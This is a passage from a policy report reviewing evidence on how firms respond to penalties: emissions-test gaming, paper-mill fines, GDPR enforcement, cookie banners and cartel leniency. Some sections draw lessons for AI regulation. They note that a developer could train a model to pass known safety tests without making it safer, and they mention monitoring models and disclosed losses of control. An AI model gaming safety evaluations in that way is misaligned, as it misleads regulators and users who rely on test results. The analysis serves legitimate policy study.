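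Real fuel consumption improved from about 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models, but Reynaert and Sallee calculate that around 65% of the apparent gain since the policy began was false. The gap between official and real consumption grew at all ten brands they compared, and by similar amounts for different kinds of car.

The same test had existed for about a decade before the limit, and manufacturers had already advertised its results. The gap was fairly stable in those years but widened quickly once fines and taxes depended on the result. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

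This study has a weaker design than Zou's. The new rules applied to all manufacturers and took effect gradually, so Reynaert and Sallee had no unregulated group for comparison and no sudden change to examine. They rely on the timing of the increase and on ruling out other explanations, such as traffic, fuel prices and the age of the cars. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than others. That could inflate the gap in every year, but would explain its growth only if their driving had changed over time.

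Customers may have had little reason to object. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming saved manufacturers the cost of real improvements, and they passed on much of the saving through lower prices. Buyers gained more from those prices than they lost by choosing cars on false information. The public bore the extra carbon emissions, which Reynaert and Sallee value at $1.2 billion a year across Europe. The simulations also suggest the limit roughly tripled what a single manufacturer could gain by gaming while its competitors stayed honest.

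Volkswagen's cheating is a clear case of passing a test without reducing the harm. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing illegal software in diesel cars that detected when a car was being officially tested and fully activated the emission controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

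Most of the tricks in the fuel tests exploited loose rules, whereas Volkswagen broke the law. But both depended on a test that engineers could predict in detail. The fraud was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Further tests in the laboratory alone would have kept producing good results.

### Fines that reduced pollution

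Rules on measured emissions have also made firms pollute less. Some of the clearest evidence comes from American paper mills, whose waste uses up oxygen in rivers and clouds the water with solid particles. Large mills must report their discharges every month. Employees can go to prison for a false report, while an honestly reported violation usually leads to a fine on the company.

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) followed 217 mills under 23 state and federal authorities and estimated the effects of fines between 1990 and 1996. A fine on one mill reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the reduction happened at mills that had not been fined, apparently because their managers saw the fine as a sign that the authority was prepared to punish. The effect on these mills fell to about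 27% in the second year.

In an average month, only a little over 2% of mills were in violation. In a state with 20 mills, a fine would reduce the expected number of violations from about five a year to fewer than two. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did, and its effect faded quickly.

One fine may have had such a large effect because fines were rare. Only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any for these pollutants, and mill managers had little other evidence of how strict their regulator was. In a state that fined someone every month, managers would learn very little from one more fine.

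Fines also led mills that were already obeying the law to discharge less. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, examined 251 mills in 28 states, using data from 1990 to 2004. The average mill discharged less than 40% of its permitted oxygen-depleting waste and about 30% of its permitted solids. Yet after the regulator fined another mill in the same state, average discharges fell by a further 6% and 8%, respectively. The sample contained only 39 fines, averaging about $32,700.

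Even a mill that usually stays well below its limit risks a fine. Mills clean their water with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature, acidity and light, so discharges can rise without warning. About half of the violations for oxygen-depleting waste came from mills that typically discharged less than half of what the law allowed. When a fine seems more likely, a mill has a reason to keep a larger margin of safety. Firms that cannot fully control whether they meet a limit may therefore do more than it requires.

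The mills also used the same process to remove both pollutants. Their efforts to avoid violations for oxygen-depleting waste, the more volatile of the two, seem to have also reduced solids. In terms of the earlier two-task example, *k* was negative, so penalizing one pollutant helped control the other.

Both studies rely on discharges that the mills reported themselves. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported higher discharges when an inspector was present, which would suggest that they lied at other times. They found no significant difference. But inspectors had to discuss each visit with the mill's managers beforehand, so a mill could have passed this check by cleaning up for the inspector, as some American counties seem to have done for their monitors. Neither study measured whether mills released more into the air or onto land, so some of the reduction may have been a shift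 of the kind Gibson found.

Penalties can also rise with a firm's record of violations. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA can classify a repeat offender as a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modeled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, and estimated the model with data on 107,705 American plants. Plants in the model try to avoid the classification because it makes later violations more expensive. A small fine can therefore have a large effect, because it carries the threat of harsher treatment later.

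According to the model, treating repeat offenders like everyone else would increase the damage from pollution by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep the damage unchanged, the authorities would have to collect about six times as much in fines. No state has abolished higher penalties for repeat offenders, so these figures depend on the model's assumptions about how plants would react. They also concern plants whose violations the authorities can detect repeatedly, and the higher penalties don't apply to a firm that has never been caught.

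### Extra inspections in Gujarat

More enforcement does not always reduce pollution. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, gives the sample as 960 plants in its summary of the same title. Random selection makes the comparison more reliable than one between plants that a regulator chose to inspect and plants it did not.

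In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator did not find a larger number of extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit, and compliance improved only slightly.

The extra visits seem to have gone to the wrong plants, because the researchers had the regulator assign them at random. Inspectors normally concentrated on the plants they suspected most. Half of all plants received less than one ordinary inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, the regulator had poor information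 about which plants polluted most, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

The small improvement in compliance comes directly from the experiment, but the threefold difference is less certain because it comes from a model that Duflo and colleagues fitted to the experiment's data. A regulator that takes bribes or favours friends might use its discretion much worse than this one did. The same researchers ran a separate experiment in Gujarat on a different weakness in the system, the auditors whom plants hire.

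Random inspections did little good in Gujarat. This is compatible with the finding that polluters exploit a known monitoring calendar, because inspections can be unpredictable in when they happen or in which plants they target. A regulator can use its knowledge to decide which plants deserve the most visits and still keep the dates secret.

### When firms shift, game or reduce

The table compares the conditions in which each response occurred.

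| Study | What the authority measured | Main response | Conditions that favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson | Air pollution near certain monitors | Shifting | Weaker rules for water and for plants in other counties |
| Zou | Air pollution on every sixth day | Gaming, through brief reductions | A published calendar, and factories or drivers who could adjust for a day |
| Reynaert and Sallee | Fuel use in a laboratory | Mostly gaming, with some real reduction | A fixed test, loose rules and large savings for those who passed |
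| Shimshack and Ward | Monthly discharges into water | Reduction, at least in reported discharges | Regular reports, believable fines and one process that removed both pollutants |
| Duflo and colleagues | Pollution at inspected plants | Little change | Extra visits that missed the worst polluters |

Polluters' responses depended less on the size of the penalty than on whether gaming the measurement cost less than reducing the harm. Carmakers faced fines that could run to hundreds of millions of euros but still gamed the test, where they could tape over a gap for almost nothing. Paper mills responded to fines averaging $32,700 with what seem to be real reductions. They had to report every month and had no such cheap method unless their managers were willing to risk prison by lying.

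More frequent measurement also made gaming harder. At sites that measured every third day rather than every sixth, Zou found a pollution gap of less than 0.3% between monitored and unmonitored days, too small to distinguish from chance. Continuous air monitoring would leave no unmonitored days to exploit, but a plant could still send its waste into a river, where an air monitor wouldn't detect it.

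### From emissions to model behaviour

Soot is a physical substance, so somebody with a satellite or a portable instrument can in principle measure it even when no regulator does. All the evidence of shifting and gaming depends on such a second measurement or, in Gibson's case, on a register of releases that the air rules did not cover. Where no second measurement exists, firms may game the rules just as much, but nobody could prove it.

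Dangerous behaviour in an AI model has no unit comparable to those used for emissions. Testers can count how often a model deletes files without permission, but the count depends on the tasks, instructions and tools they give it. A different set might produce a very different count, and neither would be the model's true rate of dangerous behaviour. Regulators could require continuous records of what a model does in use, but unlike with an air monitor, someone would still have to decide which of millions of actions were harmful.

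The evidence on shifting pollution is the hardest to apply to AI. Waste that does not leave through the chimney has to go somewhere else, so a rule about air can directly make a river dirtier. By contrast, better records of training data could make dangerous behaviour more likely only by drawing staff or money away from preventing it, and the pollution studies did not measure how managers divided these resources.

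Gaming requires only a predictable test and a reward for passing, not a physical link of this kind, and an AI developer could face both. If a law specified which tests a model must pass, the developer could train the model to do well on those tests without making it safer elsewhere, much as carmakers tuned engines to a known series of speeds. The regulator would then need tests that the developer has not seen and evidence from actual use, the equivalent of driving the car on an ordinary road.

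A single modest fine changed the behaviour of paper mills across a whole state, so the AI Office's first fine could similarly influence companies that were not fined. But the mills knew the limit and could measure their discharges against it every month. A developer that saw a competitor fined for a missing summary would know exactly what to publish, but if the fine were for poor control of systemic risk, it might struggle to work out how much more it had to do.

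## What data-protection fines made firms do

Data-protection law sets few numerical limits like those in a paper mill's discharge permit. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018 to organisations in the EU and to others that offer goods or services to people there, requires "appropriate" security and forbids firms to collect more personal data than necessary. It largely leaves firms to decide what is appropriate or necessary. The AI Act's duties to manage risk are similarly open-ended, so firms' response to the GDPR may be a better guide to how AI developers will behave than polluters' response to discharge limits. European firms stored less data than they otherwise would have, but many websites put up consent banners that broke the law or ignored visitors' answers.

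### Where each duty sits

Article 83 of the GDPR divides the law's duties between its two tiers of fines.

| Maximum fine (whichever is higher) | Main duties |
|---|---|
| 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million | Keep records of how the firm uses data, secure the data, report breaches, assess the risks of sensitive projects, appoint a data protection officer where the law requires one |
| 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million | Have a legal basis such as consent, collect only what is necessary, inform people and respect their rights, protect data sent outside the EU, obey the regulator's orders |

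The law thus sets a lower maximum fine for missing paperwork. Security failures can fall under either maximum. Breaching Article 32, which contains the detailed security duty, carries the lower one, but Article 5 lists security among the law's basic principles, and breaching those carries the higher one. A regulator that found patients' files on an open server could cite either article.

The GDPR's fines are act-based sanctions because authorities can fine a firm even if a breach caused no damage. They must still consider how many people the breach affected and how much damage those people suffered. Victims can claim compensation separately, but they usually don't get much. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) cites a ruling by Ireland's Supreme Court that people who claim only for distress should expect "very, very modest" awards.

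### What regulators punished

CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026*, an annual count by a law firm, lists 2,685 fines with complete details up to March 2026, worth about €6.11 billion. DLA Piper's total is €7.1 billion. Much of the difference may come from the €746 million fine that Luxembourg's regulator imposed on Amazon in 2021. DLA Piper included it, but in March 2026 a court set it aside and sent the case back to the regulator. Both counts omit fines that authorities never published.

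The average fine in the CMS list is about €2.28 million, but a few very large fines raise that average. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,730 published fines and found that a quarter were below €2,000.

Surfshark (2026), a seller of privacy software, calculated from the CMS list that security failures accounted for 29% of all fines in 2025, or 97 cases, up from 69 the year before. In 2024 they were the largest category by value, at nearly €450 million, although two fines made up 76% of that.

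Over the whole period, CMS lists the lack of a legal basis and breaches of the general principles as the most common reasons for significant fines. Fines for sending data abroad are rarer but very large. The three largest that CMS mentions, against Meta, TikTok and a company that sent drivers' data to the United States, add up to €2.02 billion, about a third of the total value of all fines. The share for poor transparency is harder to isolate because regulators often punish it together with other breaches. Regulators have made transparency their joint priority for 2026.

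| Company and year | Fine | What the regulator objected to | Had anyone taken or leaked data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | €1.2 billion | Sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it | The case did not depend on this |
| TikTok, 2025 | €530 million | Sending Europeans' data to China without ensuring equivalent protection | The case did not depend on this |
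| Meta, 2024 | €251 million | Weaknesses that let hackers into about 29 million Facebook accounts | Yes |
| Shein, 2025 | €150 million | Tracking visitors to its website without valid consent | The case did not depend on this |

In the largest case, Ireland's regulator compared Meta's contracts with American surveillance law and concluded that the contracts could not make up for the law's weaknesses. It did not have to show that an American agency had read anybody's messages. TikTok had to ensure and demonstrate equivalent protection, so an inadequate assessment was part of the breach. The Shein case concerned what a website did, which an investigator can record by visiting it.

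Regulators therefore imposed the largest fines mostly for breaches they could establish from contracts, legal texts and assessments, rather than for measured harm. This pattern fits the worry about AI fines better than the penalty tiers do, because record-keeping is in the lowest tier.

The record fine did not force Meta to stop the transfers for long. In July 2023, less than two months later, the European Commission approved a new legal framework for sending data to the United States, after the American government had added safeguards against surveillance. Meta joined the framework and could go on sending the data.

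### Less data in the cloud

Cloud providers charge firms by the unit for storage and computing power, so their bills show how much data each firm keeps. Demirer and colleagues obtained one large provider's billing records for 2015 to 2021. They compared about 16,300 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,400 that used only American ones, allowing for different trends by industry and by earlier cloud use. Cloud use in the two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR. In the first year after it took effect, the European group stored 13% less data than comparable firms in the American group and used 8% less computing power. In the second year, it stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power.

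These declines are relative to American firms, so few European firms may have deleted much data. If an American firm's storage grew from 100 terabytes to 150, a similar European firm's would have grown from 100 to about 111.

The drop in computing suggests that firms gave up data they had been using, because deleting forgotten files would not have reduced their processing. Demirer and colleagues found similar results among start-ups, which rarely have their own servers to move data to, and among firms that used no other cloud provider.

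This reduction is real and could also reduce harm, because a firm that holds fewer records has fewer to lose when hackers break in, even if it spends nothing more on security. In the two-task model, the interaction *k* between minimising data and preventing breaches would then be negative. But the provider's bills do not show what the data contained, so a firm that stopped storing old delivery addresses and kept medical notes would look the same as one that did the opposite.

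Complying was also fairly cheap on average. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR made data 22% more expensive to use but raised firms' total variable costs by only 0.08% in manufacturing and 0.62% in software. Increases that small give a firm little financial reason to cut other safety work. However, the estimate excludes fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, and cannot measure how much of managers' attention compliance took up.

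It is unclear how much the fines contributed. Demirer and colleagues tested whether firms reacted more strongly in countries whose regulators had a reputation for strictness. In the second year, storage fell by 6 percentage points more in those countries, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The data on reputations also came from a 2008 survey, ten years before the GDPR applied.

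### Websites that cut back and then relaxed

Most websites let outside companies, called vendors, place ads, count visits or supply videos, and many of these vendors collect data on visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors contacted a visitor's browser on more than 27,000 popular sites. They scanned the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, using software that appeared to be browsing from France.

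The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of 15%. Three-quarters of the drop happened within a few days of the deadline, so most sites seem to have waited until the last moment. By the end of the year, the average had returned to its starting point.

| Type of vendor | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24% | −6% |
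| Audience measurement | −11% | −2% |
| Website security | −18% | 0% |
| Privacy compliance | +23% | +124% |

Advertising, which regulators had criticised most, was the only large category that stayed clearly below its earlier level. Privacy compliance vendors gained the most, though from a tiny base. Sites also briefly dropped some of the vendors that protected them from attacks and automated traffic, even though the law requires good security. These tools also handle personal data, which may be why sites dropped them.

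Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until late 2020, so website owners had time to learn that the threat was not immediate. Deterrence theory would predict the rebound if owners lowered their estimate of the probability of a fine. Johnson and colleagues cannot prove that this was the reason, because they had only one scan from before the deadline and no suitable group of unaffected sites. Vendor use had also grown by about 6% in the previous year, so part of the rebound may be ordinary growth.

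Sites where Europeans made up a small share of visitors cut more vendors than sites where they made up a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A company with €2 billion in sales, of which €40 million come from the EU, faces a maximum fine of €80 million, twice its EU sales. It has a strong reason to be cautious with European visitors or to turn them away.

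The reduction also favoured the largest collectors of data. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Fewer companies received visitors' data for a while, but Google and Facebook gained a larger share of the remaining business.

### Consent banners

A website that wants to track its visitors for advertising generally needs their consent, given by a clear action. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues applied three minimal tests to 680 consent banners on British websites, each made with one of the five most popular consent tools: visitors had to do something to consent, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could start out ticked. Only 11.8% of the banners passed all three.

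In an experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the refusal button from the first page of a consent pop-up raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Websites that earn money from tracking therefore had a commercial reason to leave the button off that page.

Later audits found similar problems. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites research on the 500 most popular German websites, which found that 86% of those with a reject button used visual tricks to steer visitors towards accepting. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) describes an audit that used software to answer the cookie banners on 97,000 EU websites. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% still placed advertising or analytics cookies after a refusal. Of all the sites, 90.2% broke at least one requirement of the GDPR. The audits used different samples and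 tests, so we cannot tell from them whether compliance has improved since 2020.

A reject button that does not stop tracking is clear box-ticking, because the site shows the button the law requires but still tracks visitors who click it.

This happens because regulators pursue few of the violations they could find, not because violations are hard to detect. A program can click "reject" and list the cookies that appear. If 90.2% of 97,000 sites broke the law, about 87,000 sites did, but CMS lists only 2,685 fines for every kind of breach since 2018. Even if all of those fines had concerned cookie banners, they would have reached only about 3% of the offending sites, so the expected penalty is very low even though the violation is easy to prove.

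Where regulators did act, firms made at least superficial changes. In January 2022 the French data-protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google began adding a "reject all" button in Europe that April.

### Apps that disappeared

Some firms may have responded by leaving the market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a million during 2018. The rate of new app launches fell by 47%. Janßen and colleagues attribute both changes to the GDPR. They worry more about the apps that never appeared than about those that left, most of which had few users. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell almost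 as steeply as the number of launches, which suggests that the market lost good apps as well as bad ones.

Kollnig and Binns (2022) object in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps* that Google removed many of the missing apps. Google had announced stricter technical requirements in December 2017 and was removing outdated and low-quality apps in its first major clear-out. The number of apps in the Play Store started to fall weeks before the GDPR applied, and Apple's store had no comparable drop.

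The objection is convincing for the apps that left, but less so for the fall in new ones. Launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out cannot have been the cause. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the effect. The GDPR therefore seems to have caused some withdrawals, but it probably did not drive out a third of all apps.

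It is also uncertain whether users' privacy improved. Janßen and colleagues found that apps requested fewer sensitive permissions, though this partly continued an earlier trend. In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) found limited change in third-party tracking across nearly two million Android apps. The two results are compatible, because an app can request fewer permissions and still share the data it collects with third parties.

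### Hospitals that chose security and hospitals that were pushed

The GDPR studies do not separate what firms spent because of the law from what they would have spent anyway. Research on American hospitals comes closer. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson statistically modeled how long each of 2,386 hospitals went without a security failure. Hospitals that invested before suffering a breach had security failures less often than those that invested in response to one. They also got more protection for their money, according to Johnson's summary of the work, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

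Early investment was associated with a larger improvement when it was voluntary than when it was made under regulatory pressure. This may be because regulatory pressure leads hospitals to start with the regulator's requirements rather than their own weakest points.

Other explanations are possible. Hospitals that invest without being told to may have better managers, who would prevent breaches in other ways too. Pressure may also lead a hospital to look harder for breaches and disclose more of them, which would make its spending seem less effective than it was. Even if $1 million of compulsory spending prevents four breaches and the same amount of voluntary spending prevents ten, the compulsory spending is still useful in a hospital that would otherwise have spent nothing. Full support for the hypothesis about AI fines would require evidence that pressure drew money away from more serious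 risks, which the study did not test.

Compliance may most help the firms that start with the worst protection. Kwon and Johnson also found that complying with rules such as HIPAA, the American health privacy law, improved protection among the worst hospitals, according to *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*, by the security company Kroll. Hospitals that kept and regularly updated a security plan gained far more from their spending.

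The American government paid hospitals that attested to making "meaningful use" of electronic health records, a standard that included a review of security risks. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage of the standard with similar ones that had not, and compared how the two groups' breaches changed.

| Type of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
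|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidental, by staff | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by staff | No link found | No link found |

Attestation was followed by fewer attacks from outside, which suggests it was more than a formality. But the improvement soon stopped, and attestation had no detectable connection with deliberate abuse by employees. A checklist can require a hospital to encrypt its laptops, but encryption does little to stop a clerk with a valid password from selling patients' records. The early rise in accidents may have occurred because staff were still learning to use electronic records, or because hospitals had become better at noticing mistakes. The scheme is only indirect evidence about penalties because it began by paying hospitals rather than fining them.

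### Symbols of compliance

A hospital may buy monitoring software but have no staff who read its alerts. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) call this symbolic adoption, and call adoption substantive when staff use the software. They argue that the difference affects how much hospitals gain from their security spending.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman applies a similar idea to privacy law as a whole in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Because the law's duties are vague, companies largely decide for themselves what counts as compliance, often with help from vendors that sell ready-made forms and software. They produce privacy policies, impact assessments and training records. Regulators and judges come to accept these documents as proof of compliance, even if a company's products collect as much data as before. Waldman builds on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who described how American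 courts came to treat employers' anti-discrimination procedures as evidence of fair treatment.

*Tracking in apps' privacy policies* (2021) found that most of the apps it examined shared data with third parties when a user opened the privacy policy.

Defenders of documentation can answer that it makes later enforcement possible. The GDPR requires firms to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a firm can lose a case solely because it lacks records. CMS describes several cases in finance and related industries in which companies could not show that customers had validly consented. An impact assessment that identified a danger can also prove that managers knew about it. After a cyberattack, regulators increasingly review the company's security as a whole, and they can compare its written policies with what it did.

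This answer works only if someone eventually makes the comparison. Regulators mostly have not done so for cookie banners, and Waldman's account fits the result well. It fits the cloud records less well, because a firm that wanted only to appear compliant had no need to store less data.

### One law, one day

The GDPR took effect throughout the EU on the same day, so no European firms remained outside it for comparison. Researchers have to compare the same firms before and after that date, or compare European firms with American ones, many of which also serve Europeans and must obey the same law. Demirer and colleagues reduced this overlap by leaving out firms that used data centres on both continents, so their findings do not cover the multinationals that paid the largest fines.

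The law introduced larger fines at the same time as new duties, new rights and extensive publicity, so nobody can say how much of the response was due to the fines. Nor can anyone say whether firms put more effort into the duties in the 4% tier than into those in the 2% tier. A direct test of effort substitution would require data on spending for each duty, which none of the studies measured.

These studies are also limited because their main results predate every fine above €500 million. Johnson and colleagues stopped collecting data in 2018 and Janßen and colleagues in 2019, and the main results on cloud use end in March 2020. The studies therefore record how firms responded to the threat of large fines before regulators had shown how often they would impose them. Regulators have since fined firms in different countries at different times, so researchers could make a comparison like the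 one Shimshack and Ward made between paper mills in different states.

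## Whether firms look for and report their own failures

Authorities learn about many failures from the firms responsible for them. A company that looks for its own mistakes can correct them early, but it also creates evidence that a regulator or victim may use against it. Penalties therefore influence what a firm tries to find out, as well as what it spends on prevention. Most of the research on this effect comes from antitrust, where authorities have long treated companies that confess more leniently.

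### When looking makes a firm easier to catch

Under strict liability, a company pays for its employees' offences however hard it tried to prevent them. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argues that this can discourage a company from monitoring its staff. Monitoring deters some employees from offending, but it also helps the authorities catch those who offend anyway, because they can demand the company's files.

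*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring prevents offences but increases the fines a company expects to pay. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one offence in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the authorities detect half of the offences, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. A larger fine per offence would widen the difference.

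Prosecutors can use a firm's own records against it. In the United States, they built a case against Princeton Newport, an investment firm, partly from its documents and recordings of its traders' phone calls.

In other cases monitoring saves a company money, but less than it saves the public. Suppose monitoring reduces the five offences to two and raises detection to one in three. If each offence does harm of 100, monitoring prevents harm of 300. The standard formula divides the harm by the new probability of detection, which gives a fine of 300. Monitoring then cuts the company's expected fines from 300 to 200, so the company would not pay 150 for it, even though the public gains 300. A fine of 900 would raise the company's saving to 300, but its expected fines would then be three times the harm of the remaining offences, and it might overspend on other precautions.

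Arlen and Kraakman conclude that strict liability works well for precautions that do not affect detection, such as tighter security at a drug warehouse. To get companies to monitor, investigate and report, they prefer a penalty that depends on whether the company did so. They favour combining the two, so that every company pays for its offences and pays more if it failed to monitor or report. This also makes a company's threat to investigate its staff more credible, because an investigation would no longer only hurt the company. The drawback is that courts must decide how much monitoring is enough.

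The argument also applies to AI, except that the prospect of punishment, which may deter an employee, does not deter a model. Monitoring a model therefore reduces harm only if engineers use what they find to repair or restrict it. The legal risk is similar, since OpenAI would have had fewer losses of control to disclose to California's investigators if it had kept poorer records, although the state also treats poor monitoring as a failure.

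### A lower penalty for confessing

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that an authority can encourage offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence. It charges those who confess no more than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. If the fine is 4,000 and the authority inspects one firm in four, an offender that stays silent expects to pay 1,000. A guaranteed penalty of just under 1,000 will persuade it to report, and breaking the law remains almost as expensive as before.

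The authority saves money because it does not need to inspect firms that have confessed. If 200 out of 1,000 firms offend and confess, an authority that inspects a quarter of the rest carries out 200 inspections, rather than the 250 it would need to cover a quarter of all firms. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a large fine.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done. A firm that is unsure must first pay to find out, so the discount for reporting must be larger. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 30% chance that it has broken a rule, and an internal investigation to find out would cost 90. These figures are invented and leave out any benefit from correcting the problem.

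| Penalty if the firm reports | Fine if the authority finds the breach | Expected cost of not investigating | Expected cost of investigating and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 300 | 390 |
| 700 | 4,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 5,200 | 390 | 390 |

The firm investigates only if the penalty for unreported breaches is far enough above the penalty for reported ones. Reducing the penalty for reported breaches below 700 would achieve this, but it would also make deliberate offences cheaper. Raising the penalty for unreported breaches above 5,200 avoids that problem, provided the firm can pay.

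### Leniency for the first to confess

In 1993 the US Department of Justice strengthened its leniency policy for members of cartels, which are groups of competitors that secretly agree on prices or divide customers between them. The first company to confess before an investigation begins automatically escapes prosecution, and so do its executives if they cooperate. A company can sometimes qualify after an investigation has started. The EU introduced its own programme in 1996 and revised it in 2002. It now gives the first company full immunity from fines and later ones smaller reductions.

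Suppose each cartel member faces a fine of €100 million, and the authority has a 10% chance of discovering the cartel without a confession. A member that trusts its partners not to confess has an expected fine of €10 million. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that a partner will confess, its expected fine rises to €37 million (30% of 100, plus 70% of 10). It can reduce this to zero by confessing first, and every other member can make the same calculation.

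Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues studied this distrust in a laboratory experiment. When the first to report received immunity, a high fine strongly deterred people from forming cartels, even if the authority had no chance of detecting one on its own. Without immunity, the probability of detection and the expected fine mattered more.

### Cartel discoveries after 1993

Nobody can count the cartels that companies decided not to form, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, inferred their number from the cartels that American prosecutors discovered over 20 years. Discoveries rose immediately after the 1993 leniency reform and then settled below their earlier level.

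A simplified example shows why this pattern suggests deterrence. Suppose 100 cartels are active, ten more form each year, and each lasts until the authorities discover it. If the authorities discover 10% of active cartels a year, they find ten. If leniency doubles the discovery rate, they find 20 in the first year. The number of active cartels then shrinks towards 50, and discoveries fall back to ten a year. Discoveries can stay below ten only if fewer cartels form or the discovery rate falls again. Miller's statistical tests are consistent with the reform having improved both detection and deterrence.

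The later fall could instead mean that cartels had learned to hide better, or that prosecutors had changed their priorities. American prosecutors began to pursue international cartels in about 1991, and each of these cases may have taken more work. The reform also applied to the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare against.

Levenstein and Suslow (2015) examined a longer period in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, using records of 524 American cartels that the government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found some association between the stronger leniency policy and a lower rate of cartel formation, but no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up. Their data also include only cartels that prosecutors found and chose to pursue.

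Companies may also exploit leniency. *Strategic leniency*, an analysis of 42 European cases from 2010 to 2018, found some indications, but no conclusive proof, that companies used leniency to punish a partner that had cheated or to leave a cartel. It also found that the EU's 2002 reform had no immediate disruptive effect. Alventosa, Ordóñez-de-Haro and Rodero Cosano (2025), in *Cartel dynamics and Leniency policy*, model companies that confess to start colluding again with a clean slate.

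Competition Policy International (2019) reported a debate about an apparent decline in leniency applications. The decline could mean fewer cartels or members who had become less willing to confess. In *Developing More Vigorous Anti-Cartel Enforcement by Promoting Deterrence*, Harrington (2022) argues that authorities favour convictions and neglect deterrence because they can count convictions but cannot observe deterrence. Regulators may thus share the bias towards measurable results that critics expect of AI developers.

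### Which cartels enforcement deters

Some cartels have operated legally, either before a country banned them or under an exemption. Bos, Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Does enforcement deter cartels?*, compared how much legal and illegal cartels raised prices above the competitive level.

They expected enforcement to remove both very small and very large overcharges. A cartel that could raise prices by only 2% may not be worth the risk of a fine. One that could raise them by 60% may settle for less, because a very high price attracts attention and the threat of a fine makes members more tempted to cheat on the agreement. The data fit both predictions, as illegal cartels were less likely than legal ones to have overcharges at either extreme.

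Most of the legal cartels operated before 1945 and most of the illegal ones afterwards, so other economic changes could explain part of the difference. Bos and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics they could observe and got similar results. They could not adjust for the illegal cartels missing from the data because authorities never discovered them, but they think this is unlikely to explain the pattern. They call the result a first tentative confirmation that enforcement works.

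*Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement* (Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi) uses these results to estimate that enforcement prevents about two-thirds of the harm that cartels would otherwise cause. Its cautious estimate is at least half of that harm, or seven times the harm from the cartels that authorities detect. If that is right, a count of fines greatly understates what enforcement achieves.

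### Fines based on turnover

The European Commission calculates a cartel fine mainly from the company's sales of the affected product and the number of years the cartel lasted. The fine cannot exceed 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year.

Under this cap, similar offenders can pay very different fines. Suppose two members of a cartel each sell €100 million of the product a year, and the calculation gives a fine of €100 million for each. If one sells nothing else, the cap reduces its fine to €10 million, while the other, with a total turnover of €5 billion, pays the full €100 million.

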